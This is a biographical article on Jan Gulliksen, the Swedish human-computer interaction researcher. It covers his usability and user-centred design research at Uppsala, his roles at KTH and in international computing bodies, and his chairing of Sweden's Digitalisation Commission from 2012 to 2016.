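# Jan Gulliksen: human-computer interaction researcher and Swedish digitalisation adviser

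## Education and usability research at Uppsala, until 2009

Jan Gulliksen is a Swedish professor of human-computer interaction at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Most of Gulliksen's research is about why so many workplace computer systems hinder the people who use them all day, and what the organisations that develop them would have to change. From 2012 to 2016, Gulliksen chaired the Digitalisation Commission, which the Swedish government appointed to promote its digital policy goals.

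Gulliksen took a master's degree in engineering physics and a doctorate in systems analysis at Uppsala University, and was professor of human-computer interaction there before moving to KTH in 2009, according to an undated KTH staff profile, *Jan Gulliksen*. Olsson's *From work analysis to design* cites the 1996 doctoral thesis, *Designing for Usability: Domain Specific Human-Computer Interfaces in Working Life*, as number 189 in Uppsala's series of dissertations in science and technology. Gulliksen began chairing NordiCHI, the Nordic collaboration on human-computer interaction, when it started in 2000.

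Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computer systems. Its central measure is usability, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals with a system in a particular setting. Gulliksen has long worked with this definition. It makes usability depend on the user, the goal and the setting, so a form that suits a clerk who fills in forty a day may confuse someone who fills it in once a year.

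User-centred systems design is a way of developing software in which users and their work shape the whole process, not only the screens. Donald Norman and Stephen Draper introduced the term in the United States in 1986, and the Uppsala researchers combined the approach with a Scandinavian tradition in which employees help to design the systems they will work with. They usually did action research, in which researchers help an organisation change and study what happens. This gave them a close view of real projects but also made them participants in the events they were reporting.

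### Interfaces for skilled work

Gulliksen's early papers begin by criticising how windows were used in workplace software. Employers were replacing text-only terminals with graphical interfaces and expected work to become easier. Gulliksen and Sandblad (1995) observed in *Domain-Specific Design of User Interfaces* that the new interfaces often made work tedious and confusing instead, because they used windows, scrolling and colour badly. Bengt Sandblad was a senior colleague at Uppsala and a co-author for many years.

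Style guides, which set how menus, buttons and windows should look and behave across programs, were part of the problem. Gulliksen, Johnsson and colleagues (1993) had already argued in *The need for new application specific interface elements* that most of them overemphasised general matters or the needs of novices. Novices need help finding out what a program can do, while someone who has handled the same kind of case for ten years needs the right facts in view and as few interruptions as possible.

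The group often used health care as an example. In *Domain Specific Design of User Interfaces*, Gulliksen and Sandblad (1996) wrote that the purpose of a clinician's work is to give a patient good care, never to operate a computer. Each time the clinician has to start another program or move a window to see what is behind it, the reasoning about the patient stops. They reported having seen systems, in various kinds of work, where people spent up to 80% of their working time managing the interface. This figure describes the worst they had seen and gives little indication of how common the problem was. They called such conditions, which keep people from using their skills, "cognitive work environment problems" and linked them to stress and ill health as well as lost time.

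In *The nature of user interface design*, Gulliksen, Sandblad and Lind (1996) give the fullest account of what a designer should do instead. Their chapter starts from a model of Norman's. The designer has a conceptual model of the system and builds the system from it. The user sees only the screens and the manuals, and has to form a mental model from those. Good design makes the two models agree.

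The three Uppsala researchers thought that Norman had left out the work itself. Someone has to make sure wages are paid, whatever software the office owns, and that person has a working model of the job long before any computer project starts. The designer needs a model of the job too, but it is hard to acquire because skilled workers do much of their routine automatically, while talking to a client or weighing a difficult decision, and cannot easily describe these habits. The chapter warns against leaving the design to the workers, who know their own work best but are not experts in interface design.

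The group's method for closing this gap was the analysis of information utilisation. An ordinary information analysis lists the data a system must hold. In *Analysis of Information Utilization (AIU)*, Gulliksen and four colleagues (1997) described how to add an account of how people use those data in their work, with special attention to cognitive load. The analyst watches people at work and interviews them, noting what information they need at each step and how they physically handle the papers. The same person should then design the interface, because some of what an observer learns never fits into a written specification. Users try a prototype, and the designer revises it. The new system changes the job itself, so the analysis has to start again, in cycles that the researchers wanted to keep short.

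Repeating all this work for every program would cost too much. Gulliksen and Sandblad proposed storing the results in a domain-specific style guide, which supplements the general standard with interface elements, forms and guidelines for one field of work. Developers in that field could reuse these parts and do a simpler analysis, and users could discuss a design in the vocabulary of their own trade. The researchers said this could drastically reduce development time and cost.

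Developers tended to spread information over windows without asking what a worker had to see at the same time, so the worker had to open, move and resize windows to bring it together. Lif, Olsson and colleagues (2001), including Gulliksen, proposed a workspace metaphor in *Workspaces enhance efficiency*. The screen would be built around the work situation, and the user would move between a few prepared workspaces as if walking between rooms. They tried it with the Swedish National Tax Board. Göransson and Gulliksen (2000) write in *Användarcentrerad systemutveckling, version 1.0*, a Swedish report on user-centred systems development, that the Uppsala group had worked with the board since 1994 and was the driving force behind its style guide, in which the room metaphor was an important part.

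### Why better methods were not enough

*Case Studies of User Orientation in Working Life*, by Gulliksen, Lantz and colleagues, reports almost in passing that organisations did not keep using the methods. It presents six case studies based on interviews from spring 1997 with software developers, project managers, technical writers, usability consultants and people who adapted products for disabled users. Each interview lasted one to two hours, and the respondents checked the transcripts.

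One case was a government organisation with about 15,000 computer users and 1,000 in-house software developers. Researchers from the Uppsala group had worked with it for five years. They had introduced the analysis of information utilisation there and helped to write a corporate style guide, but they report that several of these methods were hard to keep in use after they left. The organisation was interested in usability, and the researchers rated it as comparatively mature. But dozens of people could spend years modelling data and routines before anyone saw a prototype, and the developers never really used the resulting documents. Two modelling leaders working with the same users would arrive at quite different systems. The project leader usually came from the operational side and did not know the development tools, so the person in charge of the technology could easily take control. In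 some projects, managers cancelled usability evaluations because they might delay the release.

At a second government organisation, with about 13,000 employees, users were consulted at every stage, but this did not help much, and the evaluations were misleading. Users who tried a prototype at a staff fair, for a small reward, rated it very good to excellent. In a survey, the staff appeared to have good computer skills, but this proved quite wrong when the system was released. The tests also gave users time to prepare cases that they would later have to handle live in front of a client.

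The usability consultants in one of the study's cases thought that users should not take part in an entire project, since "users are soon ruined" by it and come to think like developers. Gulliksen later partly accepted this argument and recommended that projects bring in some users only for short periods. A large software consultancy, by contrast, used a method in which users wrote the handbook for a system before the system existed, over seven to ten seminars. The developers then found that they could not build from a handbook and asked for an ordinary requirements specification as well.

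Gulliksen and co-authors concluded that no single approach would suit all kinds of development. The six cases were chosen for their variety, so they can support that conclusion but cannot show how common any of the obstacles was. Each case is also based on a few people's recollections.

Göransson and Gulliksen pointed out that Sweden's Work Environment Act requires that employees have the chance to take part in shaping their own work situation, which they took to include the software. They raised the question of whether an employee could sue over a system with poor usability, but noted that nobody had yet applied the law in this way. They found that many Swedish projects did include users, but inefficiently and without a clear purpose. A quick estimate at several large organisations suggested that usability work often took no more than one per cent of the development budget.

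### The key principles of 2003

By then the group had shifted its attention from interfaces to the process of developing them. In *Key Principles for User-Centred Systems Design* (2005), a reprint of a 2003 article, Gulliksen, Göransson and colleagues complained that the term "user-centred systems design" no longer had any real meaning. They thought such a loose label let organisations claim the approach without changing anything. Some specialists were content with a loose label, including the American usability researcher John Karat, who had defended it because it committed people to involving users but left open how they did it. The Uppsala researchers defined user-centred systems design as a process that focuses on usability throughout the development and life of a system, and set out twelve principles to make the definition more specific.

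The principles draw heavily on one project that went wrong. The Tax Board was developing a case-handling tool for the staff who keep the national population register, and the researchers took part from the first meeting. The project team agreed to follow an earlier list of six principles that the researchers brought with them. The team was to let the users' work guide development, involve users throughout, make prototypes early, test and redesign as often as necessary, include a usability designer, and develop training and working practices alongside the software.

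Users brought their own sketches and worked out a design with the usability designer, using paper and other simple materials. The designer had also written personas, which are invented but detailed portraits of typical users. Meanwhile, the software engineers were writing use cases, which are formal descriptions of the steps in which a system and its users interact. The staff found the personas far more concrete, and one user compared the move from use cases to sketching to "coming out of a long dark tunnel". Halfway through, all the participants were very satisfied.

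The organisation then decided, against the researchers' advice, to move the whole system to the web. Few people on the project knew the technology, and the web pages of the time made the usability requirements very hard to meet. The developers wrote many use cases without quite knowing what to do with them. They documented the design in UML, a notation for software engineers, and asked the users to judge it, but the users could not tell from the diagrams what their working day would be like. As deadlines approached, the team stopped listening to the usability designers. The researchers believed that dropping a few functions to make room for usability would have given a much better result, and that nobody would have missed those functions for long.

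The final list keeps the substance of the original six principles and adds what the project had lacked. Under the first group of principles, everyone on a project must understand who the users are and what they are trying to do, and should have met some of them, preferably at their workplace. Representative users must take part from the start and continue after delivery. Some should take part only temporarily, because a user who joins a project full-time soon becomes a domain expert and stops being representative.

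Four more principles govern the way the design takes shape:

- Development should be evolutionary. The team designs, evaluates and redesigns in rounds, which may be as short as half an hour, and delivers the system in parts that people put to real use.
- Everyone concerned must be able to understand the descriptions of the design. Use cases and UML diagrams do not suffice.
- Prototypes should come early, on paper before code, and preferably several at once so that the first idea does not win by default.
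- The team should set usability goals and test the design against them, with users doing real tasks in their real setting.

The next three deal with skill and authority. Interaction design must be a separate activity, not something that happens while a programmer writes code. The team must combine several professions. A usability expert must follow the project throughout, with the power to decide on matters that affect usability, which the designers at the Tax Board had lacked.

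The last three principles extend beyond the project. Work organisation, training, manuals and the physical environment should develop together with the software. Each organisation must adapt the process to its own circumstances. The developers, their employer and the client must all have a user-centred attitude. The researchers doubted that anyone could adopt all twelve principles at once and recommended adopting them gradually. For each principle they planned a checklist on which a team could decline an activity if it gave its reasons and everyone agreed.

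Gulliksen and colleagues show that each problem in the project matches one or more of the principles, but they had revised the principles partly in response to those same problems, so a good match was to be expected. Researchers and practitioners supported the list in workshops, but this tests only whether it seems sensible to people in the field. The article doesn't compare projects that followed the principles with projects that did not, and its conclusion that the principles raise the chances of usable software rests on the group's experience. The pilot does show that a team can commit itself openly to user-centred design, with researchers present, and still lose sight of the users before the end. This finding is narrower and rather discouraging, but I think it is at least as useful to a manager.

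Larry Constantine, an American software designer, criticised user-centred design as a loose collection of techniques. He argued that user studies confuse what people want with what they need, and that rapid prototyping can become a substitute for thinking. He proposed building from abstract models of usage instead, with less weight on the users themselves. The Uppsala researchers accepted the criticism but rejected his alternative. They replied that official rules never describe a job completely and that only the people who do the work can supply the rest, so a method that reduces users to informants loses what it most needs from them. This position goes further than the 1996 chapter, which relied more on the designer's own analysis.

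### Usability professionals and an accessibility standard

Gulliksen and colleagues recognised that giving one expert authority over usability could make everyone else on the project feel less responsible for it. They also studied that expert's position. KTH's *Publications by Jan Gulliksen* lists a 2004 survey of the usability profession in Sweden and two 2006 journal articles with Inger Boivie and Bengt Göransson. One article covers the current practices and future development of usability professionals. The other, *The Lonesome Cowboy*, is a study of the usability designer's role, and its title suggests how isolated that role could be.

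Boivie's doctoral thesis at Uppsala, *A Fine Balance*, describes the conditions in which such people worked. When time ran short, projects prioritised technical issues and deadlines, and cut back or cancelled the activities that involved users. The obstacles Boivie lists include a poor grasp of what usability means, too little expertise, and a lack of time and resources. Much the same problems had come up in the 1997 interviews and the Tax Board project.

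In 2004 Gulliksen also published on accessibility, which is how well people with the widest range of abilities, including disabled people, can use a system. An article with Susan Harker covered ISO Technical Specification 16071, which gives guidance on accessible software, and another, with two other co-authors, was about universal access from a manager's point of view. The subject had already come up in the 1997 case studies, in which people who adapted products for disabled users told the researchers that they usually began with one person and generalised from there. They had also helped to evaluate an encyclopedia for blind users, and found the usual video cameras of little help because little of what a blind person does with a computer is visible on film.

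### Four years in a public authority

*User-Centred Systems Design as Organizational Change* (Gulliksen, Cajander and colleagues, 2009) describes the last large study of the Uppsala period, four years of action research in which six HCI researchers worked with a Swedish public authority. The researchers wanted to know whether user-centred systems design, together with more awareness of how computers affect the work environment, could change the organisation as a whole.

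The authority was probably CSN, the agency that handles Swedish student grants and loans. Uppsala University describes an action research project with the same purpose that began at CSN in 2003, though it was planned to last three years. CSN had more than 1,000 employees, who spent almost the whole day at their computers, and it developed its systems in-house. The researchers held seminars, coached staff and took part in projects. They helped the agency form a vision of its future computerised work and developed a usability index to measure how well its systems served their users.

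CSN also had fixed deadlines, which no design method could remove. Most of its computer projects started because parliament had changed the law, and they had to be ready when the new law took effect. A team that fell behind could only drop something, and the earlier studies show what teams tended to drop.

The findings of the 2009 study concern the organisation far more than the interface. Gulliksen and colleagues discuss management support, the authority's strategic documents, the role of end users, ways of bringing users and developers closer together, and the attitudes of individuals and of the organisation. They drew on an evaluation at the end of the project and on their own experience of working in it. This material suits a study of how change happens and where it stalls, but it is weaker evidence on whether the researchers caused the change, because the people judging the programme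 had also run it and they did not compare the authority with a similar one that had no such programme.

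## Leadership at KTH and in international computing organisations

Gulliksen has been a professor at KTH since 2009 and was dean of its School of Computer Science and Communication from 2011 to 2017. The profile on KTH's website gives the dates of the deanship but doesn't describe what he did in the role. For most of his time as dean, he also chaired the government's Digitalisation Commission and an international committee on HCI, and he kept publishing with colleagues at other universities.

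### Users in agile projects

Some of that research followed up a problem from Uppsala. The twelve principles of 2003 had included short rounds of design and early delivery, and by the 2010s many software teams worked in roughly that way. They used agile methods, in which a team delivers software in small working pieces and changes its plans as it learns. In Scrum, one of the most popular agile methods, developers work in sprints of a few weeks. A product owner ranks everything the software might need, and the developers build the top items in the next sprint.

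Scrum's resemblance to user-centred design is partly superficial. Scrum has a product owner, a Scrum master who looks after the process, and developers, but no usability expert. The product owner can decide what users need without meeting any. Sprints also reward a team for finishing separate pieces, while a clerk who uses the system all day needs those pieces to work together.

Gulliksen studied how Scrum teams treat users. He worked with Marta Lárusdóttir, an Icelandic HCI researcher, and Åsa Cajander of Uppsala, who had worked on the study of the authority. The first of their papers in KTH's publication list, from 2012, is *The big picture of UX is missing in scrum projects* (UX means user experience). A 2013 paper describes the user perspective in Scrum projects as "existing but not explicit", and one from 2014 reports that teams evaluated their designs through informal feedback rather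 than by measuring performance.

These findings are less negative than those from the Tax Board, where the team had stopped listening to its usability designers. Users did figure in the Scrum projects, though only vaguely. Informal feedback also takes little effort and fits into a sprint, but it falls short of the testing against set goals that the 2003 principles require, and the staff fair in the Uppsala case studies had shown that it can be badly misleading. The last article in the series, *A license to kill* (2017), is about improving user-centred systems design in agile development.

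### Vice president for digitalisation

On 1 October 2017 Gulliksen became KTH's first vice president for digitalisation. The post covered the university's internal work, its research and teaching, and its part in the digitalisation of society, according to KTH's notice *Gulan, vice president for digitalization, from Oct 1st* (2017). KTH's development plan for 2018–2023 was based on digitalisation, sustainability, gender equality and internationalisation, and the university appointed a vice president for each (KTH, 2022).

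Much of the work was administrative. In an earlier board report, KTH (2020) named Gulliksen as leader of its digitalisation work, together with the head of IT and Joakim Lilliesköld, who ran the steering group for educational IT. The board adopted a digitalisation policy in June 2020. KTH also set up a portfolio group to weigh competing IT projects against the university's goals, so that projects such as new examination and payroll systems would no longer be considered in isolation. By 2022 the group had completed its first full annual cycle, with 30 million kronor a year for extra projects.

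The policy needed a strategy to put it into effect, and Gulliksen built one from workshops, interviews and comparisons with other universities, as KTH (2022) reported that October. It had four goals:

- stronger digital skills among staff and students
- a sound digital basis for managing the university
- simpler administration, with support designed around its users
- infrastructure that makes data available to the right people at the right time.

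The president, Sigbritt Karlsson, adopted it on 15 November 2022. In its article on the decision, KTH (2022) quoted her as saying that the university's existing approach started "from the wrong end", with tools and templates instead of the people who had to use them. The Uppsala group had been making this complaint about other organisations since the 1990s.

Gulliksen led the steering group that coordinated KTH's response to a Swedish law that has required public bodies to make their websites accessible since September 2020. People must be able to perceive and understand the content and operate the controls whatever their disabilities, and the site must work with a wide range of browsers and assistive devices. In 2022 KTH judged itself well ahead but still far from full compliance. One organisational obstacle was that the university first had to decide who could publish on its website and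 how.

The other project concerned the digital work environment, meaning the effect of digital tools on working conditions. Swedish employers carry out safety rounds to check workplaces for health risks, but these seldom cover software. In spring 2021 KTH tried a safety round of the digital systems in its human resources department. Staff from the department, a safety representative, IT specialists and managers learned a standard inspection method and went through the systems together. KTH concluded that the method worked well for finding problems and decided to introduce it across the university in 2022. By November 2022 it had begun doing so but still needed more training and evaluation. The human resources department owned the project, and Gulliksen provided knowledge and support.

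Gulliksen's post also involved work outside the university. He coordinated the education part of a Swedish AI agenda drafted under the lead of the state research institute RISE, while Danica Kragic, also of KTH, coordinated the research part. He also led a KTH team that won a public tender to define advanced digital skills, propose ways to measure them and suggest how Sweden could get more of them. The team delivered its study in April 2020.

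### Work and teaching during the pandemic

By then the pandemic had overtaken most of these plans. *The 'New' New Normal* (2022), a later article by Gulliksen, Lilliesköld and Stefan Stenbom, describes how work and education became digital and then hybrid before, during and after the pandemic. A hybrid meeting or class has some people in the room and others online. Like much of the Uppsala research, the article is an account by insiders, since all three had helped to run the change it describes. Stenbom led the working group on teaching during the pandemic, and Lilliesköld's steering group made its resources available to that group.

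According to the board report of August 2020, KTH had averaged 50 Zoom meetings a day and reached 3,300 on the busiest day. In three weeks it moved 361 examinations, normally written on paper in a hall, to students' homes. About 6,000 students had registered for them. KTH took its method from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which had had to do the same during the unrest of 2019. Many students wrote their answers by hand, then photographed and uploaded them while an invigilator watched over Zoom. KTH trained about 500 invigilators. The few incidents it reported included a teacher forgetting to give students the password to an examination.

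The report called KTH's handling of the switch exemplary, which was the vice president's own assessment. It also noted that the extra load on staff lasted longer than anyone had foreseen, that examination routines differed between schools, and that information did not always reach the people who needed it. Departments that formed a team around their courses got much further than those whose teachers worked alone. KTH wanted to phase out examinations monitored over Zoom, even though they had worked.

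A year later Gulliksen had all the staff surveyed about working remotely. In an interview, KTH's *Questions about the digital workplace*, he said there were all kinds of opinions about it, but asked whether anyone really knew what people needed to feel well and be productive. The consultancy MTO Säkerhet ran the survey in June 2021, and its findings accompany Gulliksen's covering letter, KTH's *Missiv till projektrapporten Den digitala arbetsplatsen*.

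Of those who answered, 71% said that working with colleagues remotely went well, and 55% thought that online meetings produced results as good as meetings in person. Only 28% agreed that hybrid meetings were as effective as fully online ones, and 44% disagreed. People who joined hybrid meetings remotely often felt left out and had less influence on the discussion. Some groups addressed this by having colleagues in the same room each connect from their own laptop, so that everyone took part on the same terms.

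About 64% wanted to work remotely one to three days a week in future, and 10% wanted to be on site all the time. These figures probably overstate demand for remote work. The questionnaire went to 4,434 employees, and 1,353 replied, about three in ten. Gulliksen conceded that other surveys sent out at the same time had affected the response. The consultants then excluded 189 people who had mainly worked on campus, who might well have answered differently, and ended up with 1,134 replies.

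The averages also obscured poor results among employees aged 30 or under, who reported the worst health and the most loneliness, low mood and stress. They were the least likely to feel they could do their job well remotely, and they were unclear about what KTH expected of them. These were arguably the survey's most useful findings for a university, which employs many people at the start of their careers, but KTH left them out when it summarised the survey for its board in 2022. The summary mentioned the gains in productivity and the wish to work from home about two days a week.

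### The reorganisation of 2023

The vice presidency for digitalisation ended before the five-year digitalisation strategy did. On 1 February 2023, eleven weeks after the university had adopted the strategy, KTH (2023) announced that a new president, Anders Söderholm, would cut the number of vice presidents from six to two, one for research and one for global relations. The posts for digitalisation and sustainable development would end that June and the post for education at the end of the year, and KTH would not renew the post for gender equality.

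Söderholm wanted less complexity, a clear division of roles between managers, and decisions taken as close as possible to the work they affected. A new management group that included the heads of KTH's schools would meet weekly. He said the vice presidents had served the development plan well, but the organisation should change with the new plan that would begin in 2024. He praised all of them, and the announcement contained no criticism of Gulliksen. He also said their subjects would not lose priority, since these had become part of the university's ordinary work.

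The argument is weaker for digitalisation than for some of the other areas. Söderholm could point to a clear structure for the work on gender equality, but he said only that digitalisation was spread across many projects and initiatives, which was why it had a coordinator. The accessibility project was due to run until the end of 2023, and the safety rounds had only begun to spread. However, the portfolio groups were in place by then and could go on setting priorities without a vice president.

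Gulliksen kept the professorship. His KTH profile still described him as vice president for digitalisation in July 2026, three years after the post was due to end, and his profile on the site of Digital Futures, a KTH research centre, still did in August. But KTH's management directory, *President & Management*, listed two vice presidents in July, Annika Borgenstam and Stefan Östlund, and did not include Gulliksen. This fits the 2023 announcement, so the profiles are almost certainly out of date.

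### NordiCHI, TC13 and IFIP

Gulliksen's international posts predate those at KTH. Until 2020 he chaired NordiCHI, a collaboration whose main activity is a conference every two years. EUNIS, a European organisation for university IT, credits him with founding the series. The first conference took place at KTH in October 2000, when he was still at Uppsala. The Uppsala group published regularly at the conferences, presenting its survey of Swedish usability professionals in 2004 and studies of usability in public authorities in 2006 and 2008.

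Gulliksen chaired TC13, the technical committee on HCI of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a federation of national computing societies, from 2010 to 2016. TC13 dates from 1989 and has members from 30 national societies. It promotes research on how people use computers and develops guidelines and methods for designers. Its working groups do much of this work. One covers methods for user-centred systems design and another covers disability and ageing, both of which Gulliksen has researched.

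The committee's main event is INTERACT, a conference held every two years in a different country. Three took place while Gulliksen was chair, and he, Lárusdóttir and Cajander presented their 2013 Scrum paper at the one in Cape Town. The 2023 conference in York drew about 230 people in person and 50 online, and accepted about 30% of submitted papers, according to a report on IFIP's year by Japan's delegate, Hitoshi Aida (相田, 2024), in *IFIP─情報処理国際連合─近況報告*. Sri Lanka was to host in 2025 but withdrew because of the state of its public finances, and the conference went to Brazil instead. Gulliksen had been interested in spreading HCI beyond Europe and North America well before becoming chair, and had written with others about building up the field in India and elsewhere in Asia. He later became TC13's vice chair for outreach.

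He also represents Sweden in IFIP's General Assembly on behalf of the Swedish computer society Dataföreningen. The assembly elects IFIP's officers, approves its accounts and decides its rules. IFIP's *General Assembly* lists representatives of 37 countries, along with the chairs of the technical committees and some international bodies.

IFIP lists Gulliksen as one of four vice presidents, from 2020 to 2026. Aida reported that the assembly re-elected him unopposed in Bratislava in September 2023. He also won a contested election for one of three seats on the Member Society Assembly, a smaller body that represents the national societies. IFIP expected to go on spending more than twice its income, and some delegates wanted deeper cuts. Much of the money went on travel for officers who no longer represented a country and whose home societies had stopped paying for them. The assembly also approved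 four broad aims for a new strategy, including making membership more valuable. Neither Aida's account nor the list of officers gives Gulliksen a particular area of responsibility.

Gulliksen's current term was due to end in 2026. IFIP's list dates from June of that year, before the assembly's usual September meeting, so it does not show whether the delegates renewed his term or chose a successor. Until IFIP confirms the result, he can safely be described as vice president from 2020 to 2026.

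## Sweden's Digitalisation Commission and later advisory roles

Swedish governments often appoint a temporary committee to study a question before deciding what to do. The government sets the task in a written directive, chooses a chair or a single investigator, and can add experts and a secretariat. The committee publishes its proposals in the SOU series (Statens offentliga utredningar, the official reports of government inquiries). The responsible ministry then usually asks agencies, municipalities and organisations for written comments by a set date. The government can adopt, change or ignore each proposal.

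In September 2011 the Swedish government adopted a digital agenda with the goal of making Sweden the best in the world at using the opportunities of digitalisation, meaning the changes in organisations and society that come with digital technology. The agenda covered 22 subjects, from broadband to gender equality, which belonged to different ministries and agencies. Only some had action plans, and the government wanted someone to follow the agenda as a whole. It appointed a committee, the Digitalisation Commission (Digitaliseringskommissionen), on 7 June 2012 and made Gulliksen its chair the same day, as recorded in the commission's *Digitaliseringens transformerande kraft* (2015).

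The commission had little power. Ministries and agencies remained responsible for carrying out the agenda, and other bodies were still in charge of e-government, health care and broadband. The commission was to draw up an action plan, choose indicators, publicise the agenda and report every year. It also looked after about ninety companies and organisations that had signed a voluntary pledge to contribute.

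The Digitalisation Commission was formally an inquiry with a single investigator, so Gulliksen was its only member. From January 2013, twelve experts advised him, among them a head of security, a doctoral student, two chief executives and several managers. In March 2015 the government replaced them all with ten others, including a bank's chief economist, a sustainability manager and an adviser from the telecoms company Ericsson. The experts were not responsible for what the commission wrote. The commission also consulted a "little commission" of eight children and young people, who in 2015 gave the IT minister a list of ten digital things to do or understand before growing up, such as daring to object to what goes on in an online forum and to leave it.

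Two later directives changed the commission's work. In November 2013 the government asked it to follow the digital agendas that Sweden's counties were drawing up, and to run the secretariat of Användningsforum, a forum on usability and accessibility. The forum was meant to collect examples of projects that considered users' needs from the ordering stage onwards and tested designs with users, an approach Gulliksen had been calling for since his time at Uppsala. In February 2015 the government judged the 2011 agenda largely complete and asked the commission to analyse what would affect digitalisation in future, identify strategic areas for policy, and advise on how the state should promote digitalisation nationally.

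### Schools and digital competence

The commission's first report, in 2013, covered the organisations and forces behind Sweden's digital development. In March 2014 the commission argued that digital investment in schools would have effects throughout society. It wanted the National Agency for Education to add digital competence to the curricula as a basic skill and to revise the syllabuses in seven subjects, including mathematics, history and crafts. Pupils would use digital tools to practise logical thinking, creative problem-solving and critical assessment of sources.

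Most of the other proposals were meant to make this possible. Teachers and head teachers would get training, and the degree requirements for new teachers would include digital skills for teaching their subjects. The commission also wanted studies of how national tests could become digital and how schools could offer more teaching online. It also asked for research money, because too little was known in Sweden about how digital resources affected learning.

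The IT industry welcomed the commission's proposals. In *4½ out of 5 of the Decision Book's proposals are supported* (2014), the trade association IT&Telekomföretagen praised the focus on schools and observed that the proposals largely followed a programme it had published with a partner organisation in 2013. This doesn't show that the commission copied the programme, but it does mean that others had pressed for these changes before the commission did.

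In a third report, in March 2015, the commission extended its argument to adults. It defined digital competence as familiarity with digital tools and services and the ability to keep up with digital development and its effects on one's life. Because the technology and its effects would keep changing, people would have to keep updating their competence. The commission proposed a tax reduction for IT tuition and support at home, and municipal service centres where people could get help with online public services.

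### Jobs and law in the digital economy

In its December 2015 report, the commission mainly argued that digitalisation was changing the economy, work, public institutions and infrastructure together, so it was no longer a separate technical matter and every part of government had to deal with it continually. In the foreword Gulliksen warned that Sweden had been losing ground for some years and that its neighbours were investing more, and more consistently. The commission chose six areas for long-term policy: state support for digitalisation, legislation, skills, infrastructure, data-driven innovation, and security and privacy. It made no proposals on security and privacy because other inquiries were already working on them.

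The commission reported estimates that between 35 and 53 per cent of Swedish jobs would disappear within two decades because of digitalisation, automation and robots. One source was a chapter in *Om Sverige i framtiden* (Berger, Ek and colleagues, 2015), an anthology the commission had published in June. Thor Berger and Carl Benedikt Frey, who both worked in an Oxford programme on technology and employment, wrote the chapter. The other source was a report by the economist Stefan Fölster.

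The range is wide and covers only job losses. The commission also expected new jobs, and cited research suggesting that one job in a knowledge-intensive, internationally competitive industry created three in local services. But it worried that new jobs might not appear as quickly as old ones disappeared. Earlier upheavals had hit one industry at a time, such as shipbuilding, whereas digitalisation affected many at once and moved faster. The commission expected routine jobs that needed a medium level of education to disappear fastest, and the people who lost them to compete for low-paid work, pushing wages down further.

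Digitaliseringskommissionen also asked for an inquiry into whether labour and consumer law suited the sharing economy, in which people sell services or rent out their belongings through digital platforms. Some of these people worked under conditions much like employment without being employees. The platforms avoided social contributions, pension payments and the cost of training, while customers had no company to guarantee the quality of the service. The inquiry was to consider when a self-employed provider should count as an employee, and whether platforms could regulate themselves well enough to protect both sides. In a related proposal, the commission called for a review of social insurance, much of which was based on ordinary employment.

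Several other proposals were more specific:

- The state would write off six terms of student finance for graduates of higher IT programmes if their sex made up less than 15% of the students. This would continue until the balance reached 30 to 70.
- Government agencies would send mail digitally unless the recipient chose paper.
- The Work Environment Authority would examine digital work environments and how employers handled them under existing law.
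- Statistics Sweden would find better ways to measure the digital economy, since free services and internet calls barely registered in GDP.

The work environment proposal was closest to Gulliksen's own research. The commission mentioned new strain injuries and "technostress", and noted that 58% of Swedish employees reported new technology or work processes at their workplace, the highest share in the OECD.

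### The reports of 2016

The commission called its December 2015 report final, but in November the government had extended the commission's term to the end of 2016. The commission now had to compile knowledge about the effects of digitalisation and support the government's work. Gulliksen did this while serving as a dean at KTH.

Digitaliseringskommissionen's *Digitaliseringens effekter på individ och samhälle* (2016) collects four reports published that year on the data-driven society, the social contract, the climate and the role of higher education. The commission invited researchers and people from business and research foundations to write the articles. Anna Felländer, Fölster and Claire Ingram wrote about welfare gains that GDP does not measure. Anders Ekholm argued that too narrow a view of privacy kept society from using data to improve itself. The commission took no position on any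 of the articles.

The commission presented its own conclusions in its final report, *För digitalisering i tiden* (2016), whose title plays on the Swedish king's motto. It set out four priorities for the government: organisation, strategy, leadership and competence. Under competence, it wanted people to be able to study throughout their lives, and schools and universities to teach the skills that a digital society and its employers needed.

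The commission argued that universities should adapt, largely because better-funded organisations might otherwise take over the packaging of scientific knowledge and leave universities to certify what students had learned elsewhere. It added that universities would attract fewer researchers without undergraduate teaching. The report ends with a scenario of Sweden in 2030, written by the head of an education company, in which software does all the marking of basic knowledge and teachers have become guides and mentors.

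### Praise and criticism

The Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation sent the December 2015 report out for comment, with replies due by 23 May 2016. Most of the praise was for the analysis. The trade association IT&Telekomföretagen, in its *Consultation response* (2016), called the report generally very good and supported several of its proposals. The Swedish Research Council agreed in *Digitaliseringens transformerande kraft* (2016) that Sweden urgently needed to make strategic choices and that the public sector needed a long-term approach.

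The commission had put continuous, long-term state involvement first among its six areas. But it believed its directive did not allow it to propose how the state should organise this work, so it recommended another inquiry. It developed three other proposals further, on digital mail, training for municipal leaders and cooperation over IT education, and published an impact assessment for each.

Two Lund University researchers, Ljungqvist and Sonesson (2022), later criticised the final report's treatment of education in detail in *Selling out Education in the Name of Digitalization*. They studied the report's 28 pages on education and analysed about ten of them closely. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the wording of a text carries assumptions about society and power. They found that the commission had described the spread of temporary employment as a fact of nature,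 with no causes or drawbacks, and then told universities how they "must" respond. They also found that it had portrayed students as entrepreneurs responsible for keeping their own skills marketable, and teachers as people who needed incentives to change.

They thought the choice of experts helped explain this. Over the four years, a third of the experts came from technology companies or digital consultancies. None worked in schools, and the researchers in the group came from fields other than education.

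Some of the commission's earlier work answers the first part of the criticism. In 2015 it warned about growing inequality and falling wages, and asked whether the law protected people without ordinary jobs. In 2014 it proposed training for teachers and research on whether digital resources helped pupils learn. For the 2016 articles, it also used writers from outside its expert group, including Lars Haikola, a former head of Sweden's higher education authority. The Lund study covers only ten pages of one report, so it cannot represent the commission's views as a whole.

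The criticism about the experts is harder to answer, because the commission had called schools a special priority but the group included nobody who worked in one. The government appointed the experts, so Gulliksen was not solely responsible. Ljungqvist and Sonesson themselves were not surprised that a body tasked with promoting digitalisation relied on industry.

Nyström (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Samhällets panakeia?*, a master's thesis at Lund that analysed the 2017 national digitalisation strategy and the government report behind it. He concluded that both treated digitalisation as something that happens to the state from outside, and that their remedy was for everyone else to be more flexible.

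### What the government did

Ljungqvist and Sonesson write that the Digitalisation Commission's final report formed a basis for two strategies in 2017, the national digitalisation strategy and a separate one for schools. They found identical or similar arguments in both. Officials also cited the final report in the European Commission's *Europe's Digital Progress Report (EDPR) 2017, Country Profile Sweden* (2017), and expected Sweden to adopt a strategy that year.

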